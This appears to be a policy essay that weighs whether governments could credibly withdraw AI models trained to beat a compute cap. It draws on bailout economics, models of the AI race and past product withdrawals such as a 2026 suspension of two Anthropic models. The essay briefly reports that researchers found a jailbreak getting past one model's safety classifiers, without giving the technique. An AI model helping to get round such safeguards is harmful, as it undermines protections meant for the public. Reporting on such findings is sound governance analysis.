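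The central bank can help troubled banks by lowering interest rates, but cheap credit also reaches other borrowers, some of whom will spend it on projects that are not worth funding. Much of this damage is the same however many banks need help, so a rescue is worthwhile only if enough banks are in trouble.

If the central bank could bind itself in advance, it would never lower rates in this way. If it cannot, it may still never do so, but other outcomes are also possible. Farhi and Tirole show that two extreme equilibria can both exist when the benefit of saving a banking system without cash reserves exceeds the harm from the largest possible rate cut. In one, banks expect the central bank to be tough, so they stay small and hold enough cash to survive, and the central bank has no reason to help. In the other, they expect it to be soft and hold no cash, and an extreme bailout is then the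 central bank's best choice. The banks do better in the soft equilibrium, much as the five developers do better when they all race, but society does better in the tough one.

The comparison is imperfect because a bank rescue requires costly action and an exemption does not. In the five-developer example, the second equilibrium comes from the rising cost to users, not from a fixed cost of rescue. Backing down may still have a fixed cost, such as the embarrassment of breaking a public promise. A government might accept that embarrassment for a whole industry but not for one company, in which case the fixed cost would work much as it does for the banks.

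In Farhi and Tirole's model, banks can also choose when to run into trouble. They choose to fail when as many others as possible are failing, because the central bank lowers rates then. AI developers might try to finish their models at about the same time, so that the government has to deal with all of them at once.

Farhi and Tirole's remedy is to limit short-term debt in advance, which removes the soft equilibrium. The equivalent for AI is to limit training before the cap begins, which the government usually cannot do. Their result on costly supervision may be more practical. If authorities cannot supervise everyone, they should concentrate on the institutions they would be most tempted to rescue. A government could likewise try to agree early limits with the few developers whose models would be hardest to withdraw. Breaking up large developers would not necessarily help. In Farhi and Tirole's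 analysis, splitting banks into smaller ones changes nothing, because the problem is how much risk the banks take on together. Models from five developers that each serve a fifth of the public may be as hard to roll back as models from one developer that serves everybody.

Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too many to fail*, reach a similar result in a different way. In their model, two banks of equal size each lend to one of two industries. If the banks choose different industries, one may fail while the other survives. The survivor can then buy the failed bank cheaply and run it well, so the regulator does not need to bail anyone out. If the banks choose the same industry, they fail together. Only outsiders are left to buy them, and because outsiders would use the banks' assets less well, the regulator may find it cheaper to rescue both.

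The banks foresee this. Each compares the profit from buying a failed competitor with the benefit of a joint rescue, and if the rescue is worth more, both lend to the same industry. The regulator could make rescue less attractive by taking a large share of the rescued banks. But owners left with too small a stake no longer have a reason to choose sound investments, which limits how much the regulator can take. Acharya and Yorulmazer find that when banks are fairly likely to succeed, the regulator would like to commit to closing both if they fail together. It would rarely have to act on that commitment, and joint failure would become less common, but once both banks have failed, it would rather rescue them.

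The profit from buying a failed competitor corresponds to the customers a developer could gain after its rival's model is withdrawn. This gain rewards a developer that behaves differently from the others. If every developer has raced, no lawful competitor is left to take over the customers, so nobody in the industry gains from rollback.

When one bank is much larger than the other, the small bank wants to imitate the large one, but the large one wants to be different. The small bank cannot afford to buy the large one, and it may get a rescue if the two fail together. The large bank can expect a rescue either way, and it can buy the small one if only the small one fails. As some evidence for this pattern, Acharya and Yorulmazer note that regional American banks followed 24 large banks in lending to less-developed countries before the debt crisis of 1982–84. They acknowledge that banks can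 also herd for other reasons, such as managers' fear for their reputations, so the episode is consistent with their theory but does not prove it.

A small AI developer may be in the position of the small bank. If it raced alone, the government could withdraw its model with little public complaint. If it races alongside a company with hundreds of millions of users, it may benefit from an exemption that the government grants mainly for the larger company's sake. A government worried about a general race therefore has a reason to watch the largest developer first.

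### Power plants and an all-or-nothing result

Climate policy is a closer parallel because the government threatens to make an investment worthless. Economists call an asset stranded when it loses its value, as a coal plant does if a carbon tax makes it too expensive to run. An investor who expects the government not to impose the tax may build the plant anyway.

Kalkuhl, Steckel and Edenhofer (2020), in *All or nothing*, assume that investors correctly foresee what the government will do. They find that only extreme policies are then consistent over time, either no carbon tax or one so high that nobody invests in fossil energy. Their analysis covers only the energy sector and gives the government political aims as well as economic ones. Lobbying by firms, or the government's interest in revenue, leads the government to depart from the carbon tax it announced.

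Neither outcome leaves anyone with a stranded asset, although the possibility of stranding produces both. The five developers are in the same situation. They either train no pre-cap models or train five and keep them all, and the government withdraws nothing in either case. An absence of rollbacks is therefore very weak evidence about whether the threat works. Rollbacks should happen mainly when somebody has miscalculated, or when developers race knowing that they may lose the model.

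Kalkuhl and colleagues find that the outcome depends on the influence of those who own land and fossil resources, which are in fixed supply. In their analysis, neither the lobbying power of fossil and renewable energy firms nor the government's need for revenue determines the result. It is not clear who the equivalent owners would be in AI. The owners of sites with large electricity connections are one possibility, but they could rent the sites to other users, so they may care less about rollback than the owners of coal deposits care about a carbon tax.

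### What theories of the AI race leave out

Researchers have been building formal models of competition between AI developers for about a decade, most of which concern a race against other developers without a deadline set by a regulator. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates 100 developers that compete in pairs to dominate some area of AI. In each round, a developer can follow safety procedures, which cost money, or skip them and move s times as fast. A developer that skips them risks a disaster that wipes out its gains, and it earns nothing that round if it is found out. Developers tend to copy successful strategies. One strategy is to begin safely and then do whatever the competitor did in the previous round.

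When the final prize is large and close, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster. A careless developer finishes s times as fast but keeps its gains only if it avoids disaster, so carelessness benefits the group as a whole only when the risk is below 1 − 1/s, or 33% for s = 1.5. But a careless developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize, so carelessness keeps spreading until the risk reaches 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. (The match with the 78% in the earlier example is a coincidence.) Between these two risk levels, most developers are careless even though everyone would be better off if all were careful. Han and colleagues conclude that regulating a short race is useful in this range and could do harm when the risk is lower.

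This simulation models regulation only as a fixed chance of detection in every round. It has no rule that takes effect at a later date, and no government that decides afterwards whether the winner may keep its system. In *Evolutionary game theory*, Han (2023) summarizes later work, which found that punishing every developer that takes risks can stifle useful innovation. Letting developers make binding safety agreements, and punishing only those that break them, gave better results. But the success of such agreements depends on developers being punished when they break them, and developers doubt that a rollback threat will be carried out.

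Several papers from the second half of 2026 describe the race in more detail. Gan models three companies that pass through a dangerous period of rapid progress in 18 months, and calculates that a common rule on how much computing power they may devote to research would stretch this to 69 months. Only the 69 months are a result, because Gan took the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and set the strength of the competition so that the companies would choose that pace. The companies race both because each wants to arrive first and because each ignores part of the danger it creates for the others. In the main case, the contest for first place accounts for about 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule, averaged over the two orders in which one can remove the causes. This gives some support to treating L, the loss from being left behind, as large.

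In Gan's analysis, a company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, firms prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they cannot observe one another properly, each waits for the other to give in. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continuously choose their speed and share a risk of disaster once their technology gets ahead of safety. In one of its results, firms that are level with each other pause when they are slightly past the safe point but race if they are already far past it. In all three analyses, companies react to danger and to one another, and none of the results depends on a government threatening to take away a finished model.

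Other papers include a regulator but not doubt about whether it will carry out a rollback. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a regulator sets minimum safety levels for the maker of a general-purpose model and for a company that adapts it to a particular use. Weak rules for the second company alone can make the final product less safe. The companies do not have to guess whether the regulator will abandon its rules. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines whether a regulator can promise both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to limit the delay to development. The regulator may be unable to keep this promise if safety research turns out to be too slow. A government that threatens rollback, by contrast, is able to withdraw the model but may not want to. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) has language models play users,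 developers and regulators, but it treats each group as an average and leaves competition between developers to future work.

No one seems to have published an analysis yet of developers racing to beat an announced compute cap. Such an analysis would need to include the date the cap takes effect, a government that decides whether to roll back models after seeing how many developers have raced, and what developers gain from their models before losing them. The five-developer example models these features only crudely. For example, it assumes that any developer that wants to finish training in time can do so.

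Gan's formula for arrival dates gives a rough idea of how much a developer could speed up. The paper doesn't model a rush before a deadline, because each company keeps the same research share throughout, but the formula can be used to compare different shares. A company that raised research from 50% to 75% of its computing power would finish in a little under 16 months instead of 18. At 95%, with nothing left for customers, it would still need more than 14 months. These figures are for a long series of advances, and a developer that only wanted to complete one oversized training run could speed up much more by moving chips from its other projects.

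## What happened when AI models already in use were withdrawn?

No government has yet rolled back a model under a compute cap. The closest evidence comes from a few cases in which governments or companies withdrew AI models for other reasons. In the most similar case, in June 2026, the United States government caused Anthropic to switch off its two newest models, then allowed them back into use within three weeks.

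### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of organisations that would use it to defend their systems, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The public got Fable 5, which has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

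Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026) that Amazon's chief executive mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else, and that they referred him to the Treasury Secretary. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

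Press accounts disagree about when the government set a 90-minute deadline. The Decoder and Mondaq link it to the formal order, while Axios, citing a source at Anthropic, puts it several hours earlier. In that account, officials spent the early part of 12 June trying unsuccessfully to persuade the company to pull Fable 5. At 1 p.m. they called and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Fable 5 was still running when the deadline passed.

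Anthropic received the formal written directive at 5:21 p.m. Willison (2026), a programmer, was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and he got the last reply shortly before 9:59 p.m. The withdrawal therefore took a little over four and a half hours from when the directive arrived.

Persuasion and a deadline given by telephone both failed, and Anthropic complied only after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter warning of criminal and civil penalties. This is one episode, and much of the account comes from unnamed people with an interest in it. Still, the episode suggests that a developer may treat a demand as negotiable until it has legal force, which is a problem for a government that announces a rollback before it has the power to order one.

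Lutnick required Anthropic to get permission before letting any foreign national use either model, but he did not order it to withdraw them. Herrera and Nolan explain that American rules can treat giving a foreigner access as an export even if that person is in the United States. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut out everyone.

The government could move this fast partly because it used a procedure with few checks. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, later told a House committee that such letters need no formal sign-off from other departments, S&P Global (2026) reports. It is much less clear whether the law allowed the move. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog doubts that giving people access to a model counts as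 a "release" of controlled technology.

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. It expected to get its models back within days, and a company facing permanent withdrawal would have far more reason to go to court.

### What users lost and who wanted the models back

Most users lost the best model they had but could still use a good one, because Anthropic's other models stayed in service. Willison received an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8, an older model. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud platforms and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, all lost Fable 5 at once. Sessions in progress failed, while new requests went to Opus 4.8.

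One customer, a company called Legion that makes software for lawyers and has programmers in Canada, sued in federal court. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports Legion's claim that it had "lost the latest tool at the center of its development instantaneously". Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that it could not regain the ground it lost during the suspension. A plaintiff has reason to claim the largest losses it can, and Legion had had access to Fable 5 for three days. Every other customer lost the model at the same time, so Legion could have fallen behind only competitors that relied on something else.

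Cybersecurity specialists led by Alex Stamos, formerly of Facebook, wrote to Lutnick asking him to lift the controls. The letter had 126 signatures when SC Media reported on it. The signers argued that the jailbreak only let people review code for flaws, that other models could do the same, and that the suspension hurt defenders more than attackers. Zack Korman, co-founder of a security company, replied that the letter contradicted itself and that most defenders couldn't get Mythos 5 anyway.

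Foreign governments also objected, with little result. A European Commission spokesman said such measures should not discriminate against partners (Euronews, 2026). President Macron used a G7 meeting to seek European access (Bloomberg, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models*, 2026). Britain asked for an exception and was told there was "zero chance" (The Next Web, 2026). When Lutnick began to relax the controls two weeks later, he started with American organisations. A government deciding on a rollback may likewise give little weight to users abroad.

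In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disagreed that one narrow jailbreak justified "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It argued that probably no developer can make a model that nobody can jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It also said that other public models could find the same flaws. In later tests, every model Anthropic tried, including its own small and much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report.

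The owner of a pre-cap model could not use this defence as it stands, because the amount of computation used to train a model does not depend on what other models can do. But the owner could argue that withdrawal is pointless if a lawful model is just as capable, and that argument would get stronger as better algorithms let smaller models catch up.

The company did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a process set out in statute, with clear technical grounds. A published compute limit with a rollback rule would be closer to that than a letter to one company.

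### What the government got

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but by the following Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned only for approved American organisations, while Anthropic kept negotiating access for its other partners, including those abroad.

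Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that made it slightly less convenient to use than before. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique Amazon found in over 99% of cases, but also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

The government also obtained promises about the future. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for these and later models. He kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Anthropic also offered expanded early access to important new models, staff to work with government testers, and a large amount of computing power for the testers' research. Some of this extended work that Anthropic was already doing, so it is hard to tell how much resulted from the shutdown.

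This looks much like hold-up, with the regulator in the stronger position. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government several times that Fable 5 was coming and had heard no objection. By 12 June, Anthropic had paid to train the model and launched it. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that investors might hesitate over a company whose models the government could switch off at any time.

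The brief withdrawal may also have made later demands on other companies more credible. Kessler told the House committee that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary procedure for showing new models to the government. By then, OpenAI had complied with the government's request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained about "the government picking the customers".

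### Carried out or abandoned?

A developer that thought rollback was practically impossible should have revised that view after June. A company can withdraw a model in an evening if it runs the model on machines it controls or rents. Nobody had to seize any computers, and the government was willing to anger allies and disrupt American businesses. A similar letter could not have withdrawn Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model with open weights that could write the same attack code.

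A more sceptical developer would notice how soon Fable 5 came back. Officials reportedly began by insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists think is impossible. They settled for a classifier aimed mainly at one technique. On this reading, the government asked for more than it could get and gave way in under three weeks.

But the reversal doesn't show that the government's plan was time-inconsistent. On 12 June officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or remove the models. Anthropic removed them, fixed the jailbreak and got them back into service, which is roughly how a conditional threat should work. If the danger was trivial all along, as Anthropic's tests suggest, the government corrected a mistake. Either way, the government didn't let people's reliance on a model keep it in service while officials still considered it too dangerous.

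Under a compute cap, a developer would also have no equivalent of the new classifier, because it can add safeguards to a finished model but can't reduce the number of operations that went into training it. Letting the model come back after three weeks, with no reduction in what its owner gained from it, would exempt it from the cap.

The biggest limit of this case is that people had only three days to come to depend on Fable 5. A hospital could not have rebuilt its record-keeping around the model in that time, and Opus 4.8 was available as a replacement. Rival companies' models also stayed on sale, so the government never faced the problem of the five developers, in which each developer that races makes a rollback less likely for the others. The June 2026 withdrawal is therefore weak evidence about what a government would do with a model that had been in use for a year, or with several leading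 models at once.

The Fable 5 withdrawal is better evidence about a race that ends just before a cap takes effect. A model finished in the last week will have few dependent users on the first day of the cap, so a government that acts at once could withdraw it about as easily as Fable 5 was withdrawn. The comparison no longer holds if the government waits six months.

Even a prompt withdrawal of this kind would let the developer keep some of its gains. Lutnick's order restricted access for foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but did not prevent American staff from using the models for research.

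Mondaq notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' nationality. If it does, it could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreign nationals. That would be politically easier for an American government, and so perhaps more believable, but the model would keep running in the United States.

The same administration had earlier told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and told the court that the ban put in doubt private contracts worth "hundreds of millions of dollars in the near-term", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reports that a judge struck down the Pentagon's label on constitutional grounds in August. By then Lutnick had put federal agencies on the list of approved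 users for Mythos 5. The government may itself find a powerful model hard to give up.

### GPT-4o

People had much longer to get used to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and made the standard model in ChatGPT. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and dropped GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT's menu without warning. GPT-5 did better on most tests, but many users were upset. Some had built routines around GPT-4o, others missed its warmer manner, and a few wrote about it as if they had lost a friend.

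Within about a day, Altman promised that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back. He later said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on in their work. Software companies using GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface never lost access, so the people who forced the reversal were mostly users of the chat service.

No regulator was involved, and OpenAI could easily reverse its decision. It had withdrawn GPT-4o mainly to simplify its product, and there was no public danger to weigh against the complaints, so the speed of its reversal is a poor guide to how quickly a government would give in. The episode is more useful as evidence about substitutes. A replacement that scores higher on tests may still leave people feeling that they have lost something, so a government that judges the harm of a rollback from test scores alone will probably underestimate it.

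At the end of January 2026, OpenAI tried again, announcing that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February and explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so 0.1% could still be several hundred thousand people. Some of them protested again, but this time OpenAI withdrew the model.

In November 2025, seven lawsuits in California alleged that GPT-4o had contributed to suicides or delusions. When OpenAI later retired the model, it gave low use as the reason, and it is not clear how much the lawsuits influenced the decision.

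A model that hardly anybody uses is easy to withdraw, however attached people were to it six months earlier. But this doesn't much help a government trying to stop developers from racing to train models before a cap. If the government waits for users to leave, the developer will already have earned most of what it can from the model.

### Italy and ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced an immediate temporary ban on OpenAI's handling of personal data from people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, told people too little about this, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users.

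In April Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, published the changes it wanted. OpenAI added privacy information and a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and it asked users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. Like the suspension of Fable 5, this one was sudden, lasted a few weeks and ended with the company accepting conditions. Deputy prime minister Matteo Salvini had called the ban disproportionate, but the Garante is independent of the government and set the conditions for lifting it.

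In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied the ban's effect on programmers by comparing users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, in Italy and elsewhere in Europe. The output of users in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, more people in Italy used tools to get round the block.

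The quick recovery could mean that people didn't need ChatGPT much, or that they soon found a way back to it, since OpenAI was still serving every neighbouring country. If a developer switched off its service everywhere, users would have no such way back. The two bad days therefore probably understate the disruption a complete withdrawal would have caused, even in 2023, when most people had only just begun to use these systems at work.

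### Orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further and required companies to delete models for good. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, which had used photos from its photo-storage app to develop face recognition and had misled users about it. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos, as well as the photos of users who had closed their accounts.

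The FTC made a similar settlement in 2022 with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, whose weight-loss app had collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent. WW paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy any models built on that data. The third case, in December 2023, involved Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that had used face recognition to look for shoplifters. The FTC mainly complained that the system kept flagging innocent customers and that Rite Aid had done too little to prevent it. The company accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance and agreed to delete the images it had gathered and the models derived from them.

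These orders lasted, but hardly anyone had a reason to oppose them. Everalbum had closed its app in 2020. The company, by then called Paravision, told reporters that its newest face-recognition software used none of the photos. Rite Aid had stopped using its system several years before the settlement. Customers lost little or nothing, so the FTC faced no pressure from dependent users to reverse the orders.

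The orders show that an American regulator can get a company to give up a model as well as the data behind it. The reasoning is that a company should not keep the benefit of breaking the law, and a government might want to apply the same reasoning to companies that race to train models before a cap. But training an oversized model before a cap takes effect is lawful unless an earlier rule forbids it. All three companies also settled, and none had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the model it gave up. A company that had would probably fight the order.

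### What withdrawal would cost now

Large organisations have since made leading models part of their work. Anthropic has announced that Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology company, will give Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries and build products with it for banks, hospitals and public bodies. DXC, another technology company, plans to put Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so Anthropic's count of hundreds of millions of people presumably includes everyone who had access to it. Even a small share of them would still be a large group of voters.

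Investors would also lose money in a rollback. Anthropic raised $65 billion in its spring funding round at a valuation of $965 billion. If a rollback reduced that valuation by 1%, shareholders would lose nearly $10 billion. Once the public can buy Anthropic's shares, its shareholders will include ordinary savers and pension funds, who will have their own reason to oppose withdrawal.

The loss depends mainly on how many models the government withdraws at once. Suppose it withdrew only the newest Claude model, and each of the 50,000 employees at Tata lost two hours getting used to an older one. At $20 an hour, the loss would be $2 million, which is small for a company of that size. The two hours and the $20 are both invented figures. If the government withdrew every Claude model and every comparable rival, the same employees would have nothing similar to switch to, and whatever they had built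 with these models might stop working.

A low compute cap could create that situation. Today's leading models are probably all above the limit in the MIRI draft, including the one that took over when Fable 5 went offline. A threat to roll back only models trained after the announcement would leave today's models in place, and carrying it out might cause losses like those of June 2026. No government has tried anything like withdrawing all of today's leading models.

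Businesses may also adapt by keeping a second supplier ready. Mondaq warns companies that they could suddenly lose access to American AI tools they can't do without. If many companies prepare for this, a government could withdraw a single model with less disruption than in 2026, and its threat to do so would be more credible. A second supplier doesn't help, though, if its model is also over the limit.

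| Case | Time in use | Substitutes | Who ordered it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June 2026 | 3 days | Opus 4.8 and rivals' models | US Commerce Department, through export controls | Back after less than three weeks, with a new classifier |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | 3 days, for selected partners | Weaker models for some tasks | US Commerce Department, through export controls | Back after two weeks for approved US organisations only |
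| GPT-4o, August 2025 | About 15 months | GPT-5 | OpenAI | Back within days for paying users |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | About 21 months | Newer GPT-5 models | OpenAI | Retired from ChatGPT |
| ChatGPT in Italy, spring 2023 | 4 months | Other chatbots, or ways round the block | Italian data protection authority | Back after four weeks, with privacy changes |
| Everalbum, WW International and Rite Aid, 2021–2023 | Years, but two were out of use before the order | Hardly needed | US Federal Trade Commission, by settlement | Companies agreed to delete the models permanently |

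## When have governments removed other things already in use, and when have they backed down?

Governments have much more experience removing things other than AI models. In the 1920s the great naval powers scrapped dozens of warships, many of them unfinished. In 1996 and 1997 Australia bought and destroyed hundreds of thousands of privately owned guns, and by 2023 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed every stockpile they had declared. In other cases, governments made similar threats and backed down. The United States let companies sell electronic cigarettes for years without the legally required review, and it did not enforce a ban on TikTok for a year. Italy has three times legalised houses that people had built without permission.

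A developer deciding whether to believe a rollback threat might look at who bore the cost in each case, whether anyone compensated the owners, and whether people had expected an exemption.

### TikTok's year of reprieves

In April 2024 Congress gave ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, until 19 January 2025 to sell the app's American business. Supporters of the law feared that the Chinese government could use TikTok to collect data on Americans or influence what they watched. If ByteDance didn't sell, American companies would be barred from distributing the app or hosting its data. A company that broke the ban could be fined up to $5,000 per user, or about $850 billion for the roughly 170 million Americans who used TikTok at the time.

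The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline. TikTok switched itself off on the evening of 18 January and came back about half a day later, after Donald Trump, who was about to become president again, promised to delay the ban. On his first day in office he told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. The law allowed a single extension of 90 days, and only if a sale was well under way. Trump renewed the pause in April, June and September without meeting those conditions. (Presidents have a good deal of practical freedom to leave a law unenforced.)

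A further order on 25 September moved the deadline to 23 January 2026 (Caixin Global, 2026). ByteDance signed binding agreements with its buyers in December (Fortune, 2025), and the sale closed on 22 January, one day before the deadline. According to *TikTok finalizes deal to keep operating in US* (Schulze, 2026), the software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each took 15% of the new American company. ByteDance kept 19.9%, nearly the most it could, because the law counted an app as foreign-controlled if owners in a hostile country held 20% or more.

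The government therefore got a sale, but a year late. It never enforced the ban, and the only interruption for users lasted half a day. ByteDance was also paid, in a deal that *TikTok Deal Finalized 2026* (Tokmakov, 2026) values at $14 billion.

ByteDance had good reason to expect a reprieve. Trump had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, but the courts blocked him and his successor dropped the attempt. In 2024 Trump campaigned on a promise to save the app. Waiting also made the ban harder to carry out. SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait, but TikTok US is finally a done deal* (2026) reports that the new company claimed 200 million American users and 7.5 million businesses when the sale closed.

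The threat did frighten companies other than ByteDance. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores until mid-February 2025, although the president had already said he would not enforce the law. They had little to gain from distributing the app and risked a very large fine. A cloud company running another company's pre-cap model might be similarly cautious, so a rollback threat aimed at hosts could be more effective than one aimed only at developers.

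Congress objected to who owned TikTok, so selling it to a new owner removed the objection while users kept the app. A compute cap has no equivalent remedy, because a pre-cap model would exceed the limit by just as much after its developer sold it.

### E-cigarettes and Juul

Since 2009, American law has required companies to get permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new tobacco product. It exempts products that were on the market by 15 February 2007. The FDA didn't apply the law to e-cigarettes until August 2016, when thousands of them were already on sale. Removing them all would have been disruptive, so the agency let them stay on the market while their makers prepared applications, which were due within two years. Products launched after 8 August 2016 got no grace period. Manufacturers therefore had a reason to launch a product before that date if they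 might want to sell it later, much as a developer would have a reason to train models before a compute cap.

In 2017 the FDA moved the deadline for applications from 2018 to 2022. Over the next two years the share of American high-school students who had recently used an e-cigarette rose from 11.7% to 27.5%. Many used Juul, a small device with replaceable nicotine pods. Health groups sued the agency over the delay and won. After a further postponement during the pandemic, applications came due in September 2020. By then the agency had to review more than six million products.

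In June 2022 the FDA refused Juul's application and ordered its products off the market, citing gaps and contradictions in the company's data on potentially harmful chemicals. A federal court suspended the order the next day. Less than two weeks later the FDA suspended it too, saying that the application needed more review. The FDA withdrew the refusal in June 2024, and in July 2025 it approved the device and its tobacco and menthol pods, which had stayed on sale throughout.

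The government paid nobody in this case, and much of the harm from the delay fell on teenagers who became addicted to nicotine. Manufacturers could reasonably expect more leniency each time the deadline moved. But the FDA didn't treat them all alike. By September 2021 it had refused applications for more than 900,000 flavoured products, many from small companies, which can rarely afford a legal fight like Juul's. If AI developers expect similar treatment, the largest will worry least about a rollback threat.

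The reversal may also have been correct. The FDA said it had reexamined Juul's data and considered new court decisions. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an agency has learned something or given in to pressure. The 2017 postponement looks more like time inconsistency, because the FDA already knew in 2016 that the products were popular and that reviewing them would take a lot of work.

### Italy's building amnesties

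Italy has faced the same problem as Kydland and Prescott's hypothetical example of houses on a flood plain. For decades people built homes without permits, sometimes on protected coasts or unstable hillsides, and the law required local authorities to demolish them. In 1985 parliament offered an amnesty that let owners legalize their buildings by applying and paying a charge.

The 1985 amnesty covered illegal building work finished by 1 October 1983. Anyone who built illegally after that date was supposed to face demolition. But a second amnesty in 1994 covered work finished by the end of 1993, and a third in 2003 covered work finished by 31 March of that year. The later amnesties had size limits and excluded some protected land, but together they covered ordinary illegal houses finished at any time between the first cut-off and March 2003. Someone who ignored the threat of demolition and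 built in 1990, for example, had to wait only four years for an amnesty.

In 1995 Italy's Constitutional Court accepted the second amnesty as an exceptional measure but warned that repeating it would convince people that they would go unpunished. Parliament passed a third amnesty eight years later, and the court let most of it stand, while giving regional governments more power to narrow it.

It is harder to measure how much extra building the amnesties caused, because illegal builders don't report their work and many had other reasons to build illegally, such as a shortage of legal housing or a town hall that took years to issue a permit. The dates show that people could reasonably expect another amnesty, but not how many built because they expected one.

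Demolition was unlikely in any case. Legambiente, an Italian environmental group, asked town halls about the demolition orders they had issued since 2004. Those that replied had carried out about a fifth of their orders. That is far below the threshold in the earlier worked example, where a developer would race unless it thought the chance of rollback was above 78%.

Under each amnesty the owners paid the state, the reverse of compensation. The governments of 1994 and 2003 passed their amnesties along with their budgets, partly to raise revenue. Neighbours and local taxpayers bore much of the cost, because towns had to bring roads and sewers to places where nobody had planned to put houses. If an AI exemption carried a large fee, a finance ministry would likewise have a reason to grant it.

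The Italian builders had also broken the law by building, so a developer that trained its model lawfully before a cap would have a stronger case for an exemption than they did.

### Australia's gun buyback

On 28 April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Twelve days later the federal and state governments agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, as well as pump-action shotguns, including those people already owned legally. Owners had until the end of September 1997 to hand them in. After that, keeping one without special permission was a crime.

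The Australian government paid owners about A$304 million for the roughly 640,000 banned guns they handed in, or about A$475 per gun. It funded the payments by raising the levy that helps fund public health care by 0.2 percentage points for one year. Paying was partly a legal necessity, because Australia's constitution requires the federal government to provide fair terms for property it takes. Some owners, such as farmers who could show a need, could keep certain kinds of banned weapon under a stricter licence. Everyone else with a gun licence could still own a bolt-action rifle.

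Gun owners had little time to form expectations about an exemption. Few could rush to buy more of the weapons before the ban, because the governments settled the policy within two weeks and stopped imports. Owners protested in large numbers, many of them in rural areas that had just voted for the governing coalition, but the massacre had turned most of the public against them.

Nobody knows how many of the banned guns stayed hidden, since most states had not kept complete registers. A common estimate is that the Australian buyback removed about a fifth of privately owned guns. A government can count AI models served from large data centres much more easily than guns, but it would not know how many copies of open-weight models people had kept.

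### The destruction of chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, bans chemical weapons completely and gave its members ten years to destroy their existing stocks. Eight countries eventually declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, mostly in Russia and the United States. Inspectors from an international organisation in The Hague watched the destruction.

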